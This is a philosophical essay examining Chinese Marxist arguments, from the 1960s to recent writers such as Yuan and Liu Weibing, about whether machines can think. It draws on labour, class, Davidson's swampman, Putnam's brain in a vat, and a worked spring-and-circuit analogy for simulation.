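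The inference from wanting profit to believing that machines think is also weak. A factory owner who replaces a weaver with a loom need only believe that the loom will make cloth more cheaply. The owner can be sure that the loom has no mind, and might prefer it for that reason. Xiong has explained why employers want automation, but not why they would believe that machines think. Xiong also traces both the cheerful predictions and the gloomy ones to the same class, so it is hard to see what prediction by a Western writer could have counted against the theory.

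Wiener is a particularly awkward case for Xiong because he was among those who claimed the most for machines and was also a severe critic of what capitalists would do with them. Xiong quotes him as saying that a sufficiently complex machine would acquire the essential properties of a living thing. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) begins with a 1960 article in which Wiener contrasted nineteenth-century industrial machines with the intelligent machines of his own time, which he thought had become very effective and even dangerous. Xiong can fit him in only by treating his criticism as a symptom of panic.

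There is also the general objection that even a correct explanation of why people believe something does not show that the belief is false. For example, soap manufacturers have a financial interest in persuading us that washing prevents disease, but washing does prevent disease. Xiong could accept this objection, because the essay argues that machines cannot think before asking why anyone supposes that they can. But then the class argument adds nothing to the case against thinking machines, since it only explains a belief that the other arguments must first show to be mistaken.

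An owner who wants to be rid of the workforce has a motive to overrate the machine that would replace it, so we should be slower to take that owner's word. But a party that rules in the name of the workers also has a motive to believe that thought comes only from labour, so we should treat its claims with the same suspicion.

### The attack on "Siema"

Chinese children could read the answer "no" in science fiction. In "A Strange Robot Dog", a story by Xiao Jianheng published in a 1963 collection, a boy gets a toy dog that learns so well that he wonders whether it is alive. His uncle, a biophysicist, explains that it has a computer in its head, and that no machine, however ingenious, can keep up with the bodies of people and animals. In May 1965 Wu Yunzeng, a mathematician at Peking University, gave the same answer to a national readership in a *People's Daily* article that tied human thought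 to labour.

Zhang mentions no party decree on the question. The closest thing to enforcement in Zhang's history came in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies of socialism in the party and in cultural life. The target was "Siema", a 1958 Soviet story that the magazine *Science Pictorial* had serialised in its first three issues of 1963. In the story, a scientist builds a robot that can operate with hardly any human help. As it takes in more information and improves its own senses, it becomes conscious of itself and begins to observe its maker. Eventually it tries to dissect him alive to learn more about the higher activity of the nervous system.

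In its seventh issue of 1966, *Science Pictorial* printed a self-criticism that called on readers to clear away the "toxins" of the story. The editors said the story's author had claimed that machines are superior to humans and will come to dominate them. They called both claims reactionary and unscientific, and said the claims violated Chairman Mao's scientific thesis on the relationship between people and machines.

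They may not have had a particular text in mind. The 1963 comments were still unpublished, and those that Zhang quotes contain no real thesis. A more likely source is Mao's 1938 remark that people, not weapons, decide wars. Any reader would have known it, though it does not address whether weapons can think.

The dialectics-of-nature journal also published a letter criticizing the story, from a reader named Qin Yongnian. Qin complained that the robot in the story understands human emotions and can think, even though thought is a product of human practice. Qin considered the story capitalist material disguised as popular science, of a kind common in capitalist countries and wherever "modern revisionists" were in power, which meant the Soviet Union. Three years earlier, the same journal had published the Soviet review that gave both sides of the question.

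Chinese critics read the story poorly, since it does not make intelligent robots look appealing. Its author, Anatoly Dneprov, was also an odd person to attack for having once imagined a thinking machine, because he had argued in "The Game" that machines do not think.

Zhang thinks the critics were less afraid of dangerous robots than of a clever machine undermining the Marxist definition of thought as a product of human practice, labour and social relations. Qin's letter supports this. The editors of *Science Pictorial* seem to have cared at least as much about rank, and whether humans or machines would be master.

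Questions in physics and cosmology also became political. Cheng Yinghong, in *文革理论根源與“宇宙终极真理”* ("The Theoretical Roots of the Cultural Revolution and 'the Ultimate Truth of the Universe'"), examines how Mao and his followers discussed whether matter is infinitely divisible and whether space and time are finite. Cheng argues that these discussions became an important part of Cultural Revolution ideology because they let its supporters claim that the movement followed the basic laws of the universe.

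### Computers without the question

Scientific publishing fell to its lowest point in 1967, according to Cao and colleagues, but the electronics industry grew. In the 1960s Chen Boda, one of Mao's closest associates, called for giving electronics priority throughout the economy and for people to stop believing that only large enterprises could make them. According to Wang, local electronics factories were producing goods worth 825 million yuan a year by 1968, compared with 494 million from centrally controlled factories. The number of electronics factories grew about twentyfold between 1965 and 1970.

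Many of the workers came from textile mills and neighbourhood workshops run by women. The Yangtze River Radio Factory, which the government liked to show to American visitors, had made door handles before it made computers. Wang finds in the popular writing of the time the idea that new technology was meant to form "new people" who could build and run machines, not to replace human labour. The class argument was that capitalists valued machines above workers, and this idea added that socialists would value the workers who made the machines.

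The dialectics of nature also survived in a practical form. In the winter of 1974, the former door-handle factory held a symposium on learning the subject by doing, with the development of computers as the theme. The symposium's title mentioned self-reliance but not thought.

Xiong's essay came out the following year, during a campaign to study Lenin's writings on the dictatorship of the proletariat. The previous issue of the same journal had carried an article signed Ji Si (1975), *学习列宁关于科学技术必须成为无产阶级专政工具的论述* ("Studying Lenin's Statements that Science and Technology Must Become Tools of the Dictatorship of the Proletariat"), which called on scientists to fight bourgeois philosophy in one discipline after another. "Ji Si" means "pooled thoughts", so the name probably stood for a group.

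Ji Si gives an example from Lenin that could have led to a different view of thinking machines. A British chemist had found a way to extract gas directly from coal seams. Lenin called this a great invention and said it would put masses of workers out of work under capitalism but have quite different effects under socialism. The chemistry is the same in both cases, and Ji Si accepts that natural science does not itself belong to any class's ideology. A Marxist could likewise have argued that a thinking machine was possible in principle, and that it would be disastrous for workers under capitalism and a relief to them under socialism. Xiong instead made class struggle part of the answer to whether such a machine could exist.

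The editors who printed Xiong's essay thought it could still help fight the theory of the "devaluation of the human brain". Xiong had written mostly about the Western bourgeoisie, so they added a correction saying that by 1975 the "Soviet revisionist renegade clique" had become one of the theory's chief promoters.

The phrase about devaluing the brain comes from Wiener, who wrote in *Cybernetics* that the computer was "bound to devalue the human brain", as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. He was writing about wages, and he feared that an average person would soon have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Soviet critics took the remark as an insult to humanity. According to a reader's notes on the article *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, one of them, Iaroshevskii, quoted it while calling cybernetics a fashionable pseudo-theory hostile to the people.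 He had read little of Wiener, according to the same notes, and Wiener's book had disappeared from the libraries after an earlier attack. So the Chinese editors of 1975 were accusing the Soviet Union of spreading an idea that Soviet writers had once used to condemn an American. Marx would have recognised Wiener's original point, that under capitalism a machine can make a worker's skill worthless.

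Mao died in September 1976. On 26 December, his birthday, the editorial office of the Sun Yat-sen University journal (1976), in *毛泽东思想永远照耀着自然科学前进的道路* ("Mao Zedong Thought Will Forever Light the Way Forward for Natural Science"), still promised to take class struggle as the key to everything and, in the same sentence, to modernise industry, agriculture, defence and science by the end of the century. Within two years the party had dropped its commitment to class struggle but kept the goal of modernisation.

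## The argument that thought comes from labour and social life

The class argument became much less useful once the party gave up class struggle, but philosophers at Chinese schools of Marxism still publish new versions of the argument from labour. An early version appeared in Wu Yunzeng's article "Machine and Thinking", published in the *People's Daily* on 24 May 1965.

Wu was a mathematician and computer scientist, so he knew what the machines of his day could do. He argued against the old idea that man is a machine. According to Zhang, he quoted Mao on the qualitative difference between forms of motion and argued that electronic systems and human thought differ in this way. His reason was that the formation of human thought depends on an advanced nervous system but is "also closely linked with labor". In Zhang's summary, Wu went on to say that a computer's operations are mechanical and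 not driven by the social relations that people form through labour.

Laid out in steps, the reasoning is short:

1. Human thought formed through labour and through the social relations of labour.
2. A computer has no part in labour or in those relations.
3. Therefore what a computer does is not thought.

Premise 1 combines Engels's story about the ape's hand with Marx's remark that consciousness is a social product. Premise 2 must have looked obvious in 1965, when computers were cabinets that processed whatever their operators fed in. But the conclusion does not follow, because Premise 1 is about how people came to think and the conclusion is about what can count as thinking. Gáspár pointed out this gap with his aeroplane example.

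### What "comes from labour" could mean

Wu can close the gap only by making premise 1 say more, and there are three things a Marxist might mean by it.

On the historical reading, which Engels argued for, humans would never have begun to think if their ancestors had not worked together. This claim is only about how our species began to think, so it leaves open whether something else could come to think in another way.

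On the participation reading, no individual can think without taking part in labour, or at least in the social life that rests on it. If this is true, and computers take no part in either, then computers do not think.

On the constitutive reading, thinking is a way of taking part in social life, as voting is. Someone who raises a hand in an empty field has not voted, because a vote is something a person does in a meeting or an election. Likewise, a computer that took no part in social life would not be thinking, even if it produced everything a thinker produces.

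Wu's phrase about the "formation" of thought suggests the historical reading, which has the most evidence behind it but does not imply his conclusion. The participation reading does imply it, but he would have to explain why that reading is true. Everyone who thinks also eats, yet few people infer that a machine must eat in order to think. Company, like food, might be something that human thinkers happen to need. The natural way to rule this out is to say that thinking partly consists in dealing with others, which is the constitutive reading. Wu's conclusion therefore depends on the reading for which he offers the least support.

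Xiong had already recorded a stronger version of the argument, from an unnamed foreign writer. It holds that thought arose in the course of human biological and social development, and that machines cannot think now or in the future because they lack the conditions that produced it. But a machine that has no place in society today might have one later. To prove that machines will never think, one would have to show that no machine could ever enter social life, and that cannot be shown from the history of the human species.

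### A person with no past

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that challenges any claim that thought depends on its origins. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the loose molecules form an exact copy of Davidson. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets his friends and starts writing philosophy. It has never worked, nobody raised it, and it has no ancestors.

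A materialist seems bound to say that the copy of Davidson thinks. Lenin held that thought is a product of matter organised in a particular way, and the copy's matter is organised exactly as Davidson's was. If only one of them thinks, the difference lies in their histories, which examining the two bodies could not reveal.

Davidson denied that the copy had any thoughts. It cannot recognise his friends, since it has never met them, and its words mean nothing, because it did not learn them in contact with the things they name. So the Marxist claim that a thinker must have a past has support outside Marxism. But Davidson requires only a past spent among things and other speakers, so someone who had looked at trees and talked about them, but never worked, would meet his requirement.

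History is also the decisive point in a recent Chinese version of the argument. Zhao Yao (2023), a lecturer in literature at Jilin University, asks in *人工智能審美屬性考辨* ("An Inquiry into the Aesthetic Attributes of Artificial Intelligence") whether AI can create and appreciate beauty. Zhao concedes far more than Wu did. In 2016 the computer scientist Zhang Bo said that self-consciousness was humanity's last line of defence and that no AI system had it. Zhao finds this hard to maintain after ChatGPT and grants that AI has to some degree acquired both self-consciousness and consciousness of objects.

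Zhao then argues that these are not the human kind. Human self-consciousness is the ability to treat oneself as an object and an object as oneself. A carpenter who sees her own skill in a finished table does both. People developed this ability over a long history of productive labour, by changing nature and recognising themselves and one another in the results, so it is a relation among people as well as a faculty in each of them. Zhao holds that AI acquired its self-consciousness abruptly, from code and data, and so has only the ordinary instinct for telling oneself from others, a stage before independent self-consciousness. Zhao concludes that AI can make beautiful forms only by drawing on people's accumulated experience, and does not yet create or enjoy beauty in its own right.

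Zhao argues that people first liked certain forms because they were useful, and over time came to enjoy them for their own sake. In Zhao's account, an AI system takes over these forms without the purposes they once served. This may well be right about AI, but it is also true of a young painter who inherited a love of symmetry without ever needing it to make something useful, such as a pot that stands upright, and nobody doubts that the painter enjoys symmetry.

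Zhao looks for support in a thought experiment by another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam. A scientist removes a sleeping person's brain, keeps it alive in a vat, and feeds its nerves such convincing signals that the person notices no difference. Putnam argued that when a brain in a vat thinks there is a tree in front of it, it is not thinking about real trees, because nothing connects its word "tree" to them. Zhao takes this to mean that concepts are possible only through social agreement, and calls Putnam's view close to Marx's view of practice.

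The example does not suit the purpose, because Putnam's argument works for brains that have always been in vats. The person in Zhao's retelling climbed trees and talked about them until last night, and presumably can still think about them. A lifelong vat brain has no connection with trees, but engineers can give a robot some connection by fitting it with cameras and arms.

It is much easier to believe that the copy thinks if a machine makes it from a living person, atom by atom, than if lightning produces it by accident. Everything in the machine's copy comes from someone who grew up among others and worked, so it has a history at second hand. But a Marxist who accepts a second-hand history has to consider language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. Engineers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so they too have a human history at second hand, though a much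 thinner one. Zhao admits to a similar difficulty about implants that join a machine to a human mind, and leaves much of it to be settled in the future.

Someone who holds the constitutive reading would answer Davidson's case differently, saying that the copy has no thoughts when it forms and acquires them as Davidson's friends begin to argue with it. Hardly anything in its head need change in the meantime, just as printed paper becomes money when the bank issues it, with no change in the paper. I find no contradiction in this answer, but it implies that a thinker doesn't need a past.

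 All that counts is whether the copy now has a place among other people.

### A child who has never worked

If the participation reading means labour in the ordinary sense, it is false, because people who have never worked can think. A four-year-old who asks why the moon follows the car is thinking. Some people with severe disabilities will never be able to work, and they think too.

A good Marxist reply is that the child lives among people who work and learns to speak from them. Other people made its spoon and building blocks and showed it how to use them. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky built a theory of development on this idea around 1930. In his theory, a child first solves problems by talking with an adult and later solves them alone by talking silently to itself, so much of what we call thinking is silent speech learned from conversation.

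This reply saves the participation reading by changing it so that the child takes part in upbringing and talk, while labour moves to the background as what feeds the household. Premise 2 then has to change as well. Wu must now say that nobody talks to a computer, corrects it or teaches it to use words, not only that it does not labour. That was a safe claim about the computers of 1965, but it is not true of a chatbot.

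The argument also has trouble with whether labour or thought came first. An ape that could not plan at all could hardly have set out to make a tool, and Engels's foxes plan without having learned to through labour. Marxists usually answer that labour and thought improved each other, which is plausible. But if some planning had to exist before labour, then labour explains only how thought developed into its human form, not why thought existed at all.

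### An agent that works for a fee

Suppose a firm hires out an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out whole tasks by itself. A client orders a market report and pays the firm for it. The agent divides the work with two human colleagues and several other agents, writes its part, and revises the second chapter after a colleague complains about it. It is hard to still claim in this case that the social relations of labour do not drive the machine's operations, because the client's order started those operations and the colleague's complaint changed their course.

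Zhang asks whether labour is still uniquely human if a robot can do both physical and intellectual work, and whether the social relations that produce thought already include machines. Her example is "The Rural Doctor", a 1963 children's story by Liu Xingshi.

A commune acquires a robot doctor, a square machine with a stethoscope. It makes mistakes in difficult cases until people fit it with a television so that human doctors can advise remotely. The villagers, who used to call it "that machine", begin to call it "our doctor". The narrator suspects that they would refuse to exchange it for a living doctor.

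The villagers' affection for the machine does not show that it thinks, since people also grow fond of things that do not think, such as bicycles. But if thinking depends on having a place among others, how the others treat the machine is relevant, and a Marxist needs a reason to discount that treatment.

One reason comes from Marx's definition of labour power. Xiao Feng, a professor of Marxism who has written on what *Capital* can teach about AI, quotes Marx as defining it as the physical and mental capacities of a living human body, which a person uses to produce anything useful. By this definition the agent does not labour, whatever it produces and whether or not its work creates economic value. Marx could reasonably mention only humans, since he was explaining what workers sell to employers. But his definition does not help us decide whether the agent can think, because the argument would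 be that it cannot think because it does not labour, and does not labour because it is not human.

Yuan (2021) gives a fuller answer in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* Yuan teaches at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University, where Xiong had worked. His argument is based on practice, the activity by which people deliberately change the world, and whose basic form is labour. He argues that practice, even more than reason, makes people human, and that AI cannot engage in practice. He concludes that AI is not human, and so will never surpass people in every respect or rule over them.

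Yuan gives two reasons for saying that AI cannot practise. The first is that practice has a subjective side. People start with a purpose, as Marx's architect does, whereas AI carries out instructions. Even when it "learns", its algorithm has fixed in advance how and what it can learn. People invent things that nature would never have produced, such as trains and electric lamps, but AI cannot go beyond its rules. People also know what they are doing, whereas the program AlphaGo, he says, did not know it was playing Go when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

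Yuan's other reason is that AI has no part in the two-way exchange between people and the things they work on. Guided by their needs, people put their knowledge, ideals and skill into a product, and by working on it they come to understand it better and develop themselves. Yuan argues that AI has no needs, from food and clothing to beauty, and lacks even the instinctive needs of an animal. He also argues that it does not really learn from things, because its makers have to give it a new algorithm when it is used outside the setting they designed it for.

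Some of these claims are now outdated. AlphaGo could only play Go, but a language model can draft a contract and correct a computer program without a new algorithm for each task. The claim that AI cannot produce anything new is also outdated, as is the Soviet claim that machines only calculate.

Yuan's claims about purpose and self-awareness have a different weakness, because they are already claims about the mind. If he can show that AI has no purposes and does not know what it is doing, he has shown most of what Wu wanted to prove, and adding that AI therefore cannot practise contributes little. If he infers that AI has no purposes from its inability to practise, his argument is circular. He actually supports the claims with Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for handling Chinese characters and gives answers that outsiders take for a native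 speaker's. Searle's argument has nothing to do with labour, since the man works and is a member of society but still does not understand Chinese.

The fact that AI is not human also does not show that it will never rule us. Yuan believes that people who fear AI tacitly assume it is a more capable kind of human being. They need not assume this, since a thing can get out of control without being human or having a mind, as epidemics do. His main practical conclusion, that the dangers of AI come chiefly from its use under capitalism, needs a different argument.

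His point about needs is his best. It requires no assumptions about the mind, because a plant needs water and has no mind. It also explains what is missing from the agent's working life. Its human colleagues work because they have rent to pay, and they get tired, resent unfair treatment and may go on strike. The agent's fee goes to the firm, and the agent is no better off when the client is pleased. Andryushchenko made much the same point in 1960 about the toy that a collision could not hurt.

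Engineers could make an agent that has to earn its own running costs and shuts down if it fails. Yuan could reply that this need belongs to the engineers, who could remove it at any time, whereas nobody can decide to stop needing water. The difference is real, but it is not clear why it should matter to thinking. A need explains why someone takes the trouble to think. If an agent without needs follows a proof, finds a gap and repairs it, its lack of needs seems irrelevant. That lack is a better reason to deny that machines have *yishi*, with its feelings and purposes, than to deny that they have *siwei*, or thinking, which is what Wu was writing about.

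### Ideas that other people made

Another Marxist reply is that the agent inherits the products of social life without living in society. It can write about grief or office politics because millions of people who had experienced them wrote about them first.

Liu Weibing, an associate professor at Fudan University's School of Marxism in Shanghai, develops this idea in detail in *人工智能会生成意识形态吗？* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Generate Ideology?", 2025). In Marxist usage, an ideology is a set of ideas that serves the interests of a class, often while passing for general truth. Liu thinks nobody can say whether AI produces ideology without first settling whether it has consciousness. Whether AI produces ideology had become a practical question because the Chinese model DeepSeek grew hugely popular early in 2025 and local governments were connecting it to their administrative systems.

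Liu Weibing starts from Marx's view of consciousness as a social product of human practice. AI chats, paints and writes code, which the article calls "consciousness" phenomena, always in quotation marks. Liu Weibing explains these phenomena by tracing how AI is produced. Workers sort and label raw data so that a machine can recognise what is in it, and this work gives the machine its first appearance of consciousness. Engineers design the algorithms that classify the data and generalise from it, and the trained model stores the result.

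In *Capital*, Marx described the collective worker, meaning all the people who together make a product that none of them makes alone. Liu Weibing argues that AI extends this arrangement from material goods to ideas. Writers once had to gather material and draw general conclusions from it by themselves, but now data workers do the gathering and engineers do the generalising. Many people's work goes into the machine's ideas, even though it seems to produce them with nobody present. Liu Weibing concludes that AI has no independent consciousness, and that what looks like its consciousness is an extension of ours.

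Liu Weibing likewise argues that ideology comes from how people use the technology, not from the technology itself. A company that selects and labels data for profit will get a model that spreads ideas good for profit, such as consumerism. Liu Weibing says that public uses of AI under the party's leadership will instead serve the people and spread the "mainstream ideology". This contrast rests on who is in charge, and the article compares no actual models to support it. Liu Weibing also expects any widespread use of AI to encourage people to ask whether something is the case and neglect whether it is good.

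The attention to hidden labour is valuable. Zhang cites a similar observation by the scholar Xiao Liu about a 1981 Chinese story in which a robot doctor treats leukaemia and advanced liver cancer without help. Such a machine would look independent only because readers do not see the programmers, doctors and engineers who turned medical knowledge into code.

But it does not follow that the machine has no thoughts. Liu Weibing also holds that each person's consciousness is social consciousness in an individual form. We all learned our language, our arithmetic and most of our opinions from other people, partly through the labour of teachers, and we still have minds. So the labour other people put into forming a mind does not show that the mind is absent.

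So the pupil and the model must differ in some other way. Liu Weibing suggests that AI's output is statistically determined, and so lacks the uncertainty of human thought and the sudden insights that come with it. This is unconvincing, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and few people would call that freedom of thought. The argument is also a strange one for materialists to make, since they generally expect the brain to obey laws of nature too.

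A Marxist could instead point out that after the lessons, the pupil lives among other people, revises what the teachers said and has to answer for the results. Many chatbots forget a conversation once it is over. But this difference is shrinking, because engineers can give an agent a memory and keep it working on one project for months.

Even if nobody regards the agent as a real member of society, that cannot settle whether it thinks. The Roman writer Varro classed slaves as farm equipment that could speak, but slaves thought regardless of what their owners called them. Marxists in particular would not let the owners' view decide the matter. To distinguish the slaves from the agent, they need to point to something in how the slaves lived. The obvious candidate is that slaves had needs of their own and suffered when these went unmet. The reply about inherited products therefore leads back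 to the reply about needs.

Liu Weibing also makes a concession that is hard to reconcile with the whole argument. Drawing on a 2021 review by Chinese researchers, the article lists five approaches to building machine consciousness. Liu Weibing holds that symbolic programs and artificial neural networks can produce only behaviour that looks conscious, but that networks of living nerve cells, quantum computers and machines joined to brains have some chance of producing consciousness itself, although technical limits and ethical concerns have slowed the work. But neither nerve cells in a dish nor a quantum computer has ever laboured or belonged to a society. If they could become conscious anyway, the obstacle for an ordinary computer must be its material or the way it works.

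## The argument that machines and brains are different forms of matter in motion

In 1963, Xiong argued that a computer and a brain are different forms of matter in motion, and that finding things they have in common does not remove that difference.

He was arguing against people he calls mechanists. One, whom he quotes without naming, held that living things are machines and that man is the most perfect cybernetic machine known so far. On this view, the only difference between a brain and the controls of an anti-aircraft gun is that the brain is a better machine.

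### What a thermostat shares with a body

Xiong concedes much to the mechanists. An ordinary machine repeats one movement, but an automatic control system adjusts what it does when its surroundings change. He accepts that this makes it somewhat adaptable and flexible, like a living thing, and that cybernetics grew out of the study of laws that machines and organisms share. A thermostat, for example, uses feedback to keep a room at a set temperature, and the human body uses feedback to regulate its own temperature by sweating and shivering.

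Xiong then turns to Engels's ranking of processes from mechanical up to social. A higher form of motion keeps some features of the lower ones. A person who falls off a roof accelerates just as a brick does, but the laws of falling do not explain why the person was there. For Xiong, feedback and information processing are among the things that connect the levels. Because they occur at several levels, finding them in a machine does not show which level it has reached, so a computer that processes information is not necessarily thinking.

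This is a good reply to anyone who argues that machines can think because they and brains both use feedback. But it only removes a reason for believing that they can. A computer that shares feedback with a thermostat might still share something else with a brain.

Xiong's conclusion that machines cannot think relies on the claim that nobody can reduce a higher form of motion to a lower one. Even if he is right, people can sometimes reproduce a thing without being able to explain it. For example, the chemistry of ink does not explain why a poem is sad, but a photocopier will copy the poem along with the ink.

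The same difficulty affects a recent version of the argument. In *机器无心人有心* ("Machines Have No Mind, but People Do"), Zhang Liang and Yu Quanlin (2024), philosophers at Nanjing University, argue that nobody can explain culturally shaped mental activity in purely physical terms, and that people cannot use machines to create consciousness. But even if no description of nerve cells could ever explain the particular sadness that a Chinese reader finds in a Tang poem, a working copy of the reader's brain might still feel it.

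Xiong also describes life, thought and society as higher forms of motion, but his list of five forms a few lines later includes life and society and omits thought. He does not say whether thought belongs with life or with society. If it belongs with life, a machine would have to be alive to think, and if it belongs with society, a machine would have to join one, which returns us to the argument from labour.

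### A weight and a circuit

Xiong uses the idea of simulation (*moni*) to explain how a machine so unlike a brain can do so much of a brain's work. Simulation means reproducing some features of a process in another medium. He says that because the world is materially one, different kinds of matter sometimes obey similar laws and show the same quantitative relations. He supports this with Lenin's remark that differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change, are strikingly similar in different fields.

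Lenin had taken the remark from the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann and used it against the followers of Mach. He thought that if unrelated parts of nature obey the same equations, the unity must lie in nature and not in how we describe our sensations. Semkov had used the remark to emphasize the similarity between people and machines, but Xiong uses it to show that such a similarity proves little.

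The standard example is a weight on a spring, which The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Linear Systems and Review* sets beside an electrical circuit. The circuit has a coil, which resists changes in the current; a resistor, which resists the current itself; and a capacitor, which stores charge. The equations are:

m (d²x/dt²) + c (dx/dt) + kx = F

L (d²q/dt²) + R (dq/dt) + q/C = V

In the first, *x* is the weight's distance from its resting point, *m* its mass, *c* the friction, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *F* any outside force. In the second, *q* is the charge on the capacitor, *L* the inductance of the coil, *R* the resistance, *C* the capacitance and *V* any outside voltage. Apart from the letters, the two equations are the same.

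A 2-kilogram weight is attached to a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, ignoring friction for now. The matching circuit has a coil of 2 henries and a capacitor of 0.02 farads, because 1 divided by 0.02 is 50. One coulomb of charge stands for one metre. If someone pulls the weight 10 centimetres from its resting point, puts 0.1 coulombs on the capacitor, and releases both at the same moment, the distance in metres and the charge in coulombs both equal 0.1 cos 5*t*, where *t* is the time in seconds.

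| Seconds after release | Position of the weight | Voltage across the capacitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 5.0 V |
| 0.100 | 8.8 cm | 4.4 V |
| 0.314 | 0 cm | 0 V |
| 0.628 | −10 cm | −5.0 V |
| 1.257 | 10 cm | 5.0 V |

Doubling the voltmeter reading gives the weight's position in centimetres. This still works when there is friction. If friction holds the weight back with 2 newtons for every metre per second of speed, a 2-ohm resistor has the corresponding effect in the circuit. After one full swing, the weight returns to only 5.3 centimetres and the voltage to about 2.7 volts.

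Engineers have used this to test designs without building them. The Feynman Lectures on Physics describe how to test a car's suspension with an electrical circuit. Coils represent the inertia of the wheels, capacitors the springs and resistors the shock absorbers, while a varying voltage represents the bumpy road. The engineer can try a stiffer spring by turning a dial.

But no part of the circuit swings 10 centimetres to and fro. The weight would ring a bell hung at the end of its path, and the circuit would not. Charge does flow back and forth in the circuit, but Xiong's point is that, in Engels's terms, this motion is physical and the weight's is mechanical. He says that digital computers can also solve such equations and, with suitable algorithms, can simulate further processes. He values the method and objects only when people treat a likeness between two forms of motion as the whole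 truth about them. He cites Mao's view that a form's particular contradiction distinguishes it from the others.

### Is thinking more like moving or more like adding?

The computer could simulate an abacus instead of a weight. A shopkeeper slides the beads to add 17 and 25, and gets 42. The computer calculates where each bead would go and also gets 42. It has not moved any beads, but its sum is a real sum, and the shopkeeper can use it to give change.

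So the example of the circuit supports Xiong only if thinking is like the swinging of the weight. But thinking (*siwei*) includes inferring, which looks much more like addition, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. Xiong comes close to conceding this early in the essay, where he counts calculation and formal logical inference as mental labour and says that computers can take over some of it and do it tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times as fast as people. He calls it absurd, however, to think that human thinking consists only of handling numbers, symbols and terms by formal rules.

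That may well be absurd, but it moves the dispute to the rest of thinking, such as forming a new concept. The way to find out what a machine can do there is to look at what it does. Saying in advance that the machine only simulates doesn't settle the question, because the abacus shows that simulating some activities is also performing them.

Xiong could give a better reply. The circuit's 4.4 volts stand for 8.8 centimetres only because somebody chose that scale. Another engineer could use the same circuit, with a different scale, to study the shaking of a bridge. Perhaps the computer's 42 is likewise a sum only for the shopkeeper, whereas a person who adds in her head needs nobody else to read the answer. Two psychologists, Wei Baomin and Peng Danling, make this argument in *关于意识问题* ("On the Question of Consciousness"), an article from the 1990s. They say that a computer performs logical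 operations on symbols whose meaning it does not understand, so only people can interpret the result.

This is true of a voltmeter that someone has to read, but less clearly true of a robot that measures its distance from a wall, calculates when to brake, and stops. If the robot calculates wrongly, it hits the wall however anyone interprets its numbers.

Even then, the robot may be doing what a thinker does without thinking. Harnad, in *The Annotation Game*, points out that Turing was really asking whether machines can do what thinkers do. The circuit fails this kind of test because it cannot ring the bell. A program that finds the gap in a proof passes a small part of it, because it has done a mathematician's work. The examples of the spring and the circuit don't settle whether anything more has to happen inside the program for this to count as thinking.

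Xiong's comparison works better for pain. If a program calculates the course of a headache, nobody supposes that the computer has one. Feelings belong to *yishi*, consciousness in the broad Marxist sense, and a simulated feeling can easily seem as far from a real one as the circuit is from the swinging weight. But this impression is not a proof, because it assumes that pain is more than a pattern of activity, which someone who expects conscious machines would deny.

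### Why quantity might not turn into quality

Xiong himself raises the most awkward objection. Some computers of his day could already carry out operations that nobody had directly planned. He asks why, if quantity turns into quality, computers should not start to think once they are complex enough.

His essay quotes a passage from Wiener that makes the objection sound almost Marxist. Wiener says that a control system takes in new information very slowly at first, begins to catch up past a certain point, and eventually has acquired far more than its makers put into it. He expects it to become lifelike then. The Chinese version calls the turning point a *guanjiedian*, or "node", the word Chinese Marxists also use for the point where quantity becomes quality.

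Xiong replies that dialectical materialists have never denied that one form of motion can turn into another. But such a change requires certain conditions, and a lifeless machine meets none of those needed to become a thinking brain. Xiong argues that a machine can simulate thought in some respects but can never develop into matter like the human brain, which is highly organised and the product of a long biological evolution.

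Xiong does not say what the conditions for thought are. Other Marxist examples do specify conditions. Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level and at about 70 on top of Everest, and a fertile hen's egg needs roughly three weeks of steady warmth. Without a similar account of thought, engineers could supply the missing condition without anyone knowing. Xiong also answers the objection that a machine might come to think by saying that it will never become a brain. This answer is enough only if nothing but a brain can think, which is what the two sides disagree about.

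His wording does contain three hints, one of which is that the machine is lifeless. This cannot be the whole obstacle for a Marxist, because Marxists hold that everything on the early Earth was lifeless and that some of it became alive and later began to think. Xiong could reply that matter has to move up the ranking one step at a time, so a computer, whose motion is physical, cannot skip the chemical and biological steps. But the ranking is the order in which nature produced things, and people do not always have to follow it, as chemists showed when they made Engels's red dye without the madder plant.

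Another condition for thinking that is hinted at is organisation, which Lenin had also stressed. But engineers can organise matter, so if this is the condition, Xiong's "never" is only a guess about what they will achieve.

The remaining difference is the long biological evolution. Gao and Chen (2021), in *On the Difference Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, describe AI as opening a technological path of evolution after the biological and cultural ones. Their article comes from a school of Marxism, so it seems a Marxist can at least accept that machines have an evolution of their own. Xiong would need to explain why only biological evolution counts. If he says that only biological evolution has ever led to thought, he is right about the past, but his answer is open to Gáspár's objection about aeroplanes.

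Yuan judges today's systems much as Xiong does. He recounts how the American researcher Frank Rosenblatt decided in 1957 that it would be easier to build a device modelled on the brain, and let it acquire abilities by itself, than to write down rules for intelligent behaviour. Artificial neural networks descend from that device. Yuan says that they are algorithms inspired by nerve cells, that in essence they calculate, and that they are not copies of the brain, whose workings remain largely unknown. He adds that since AI is unaware of what it does, its activity counts only as mechanical motion. In Engels's ranking, however, the currents in a computer chip are physical motion, one step higher. Yuan seems to use "mechanical" to mean "without awareness". If so, he takes the term from Engels's ranking but does not derive his conclusion from the ranking.

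Unlike Xiong, Wei and Peng state a condition for consciousness. In their theory, a person is conscious when a region of high energy forms in the brain's network and travels through it. They compare this region to a computer's central processor. Someone who breaks off a task to deal with something urgent is like a computer handling an interrupt, and someone who forgets the first task after a string of interruptions is like a computer whose temporary storage has overflowed. But they say the region moves around the brain and changes the connections it passes through, while the processor stays in place and runs programs that do not change as they run.

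For Wei and Peng, the most important difference between a person and a computer is what each can take in. A person can perceive anything in the world, and gradually comes to know herself by getting to know the things around her. The computers Wei and Peng knew could take in only a limited set of symbols and their combinations. They argue that such a machine cannot get to know its surroundings, so it can never discover that it exists.

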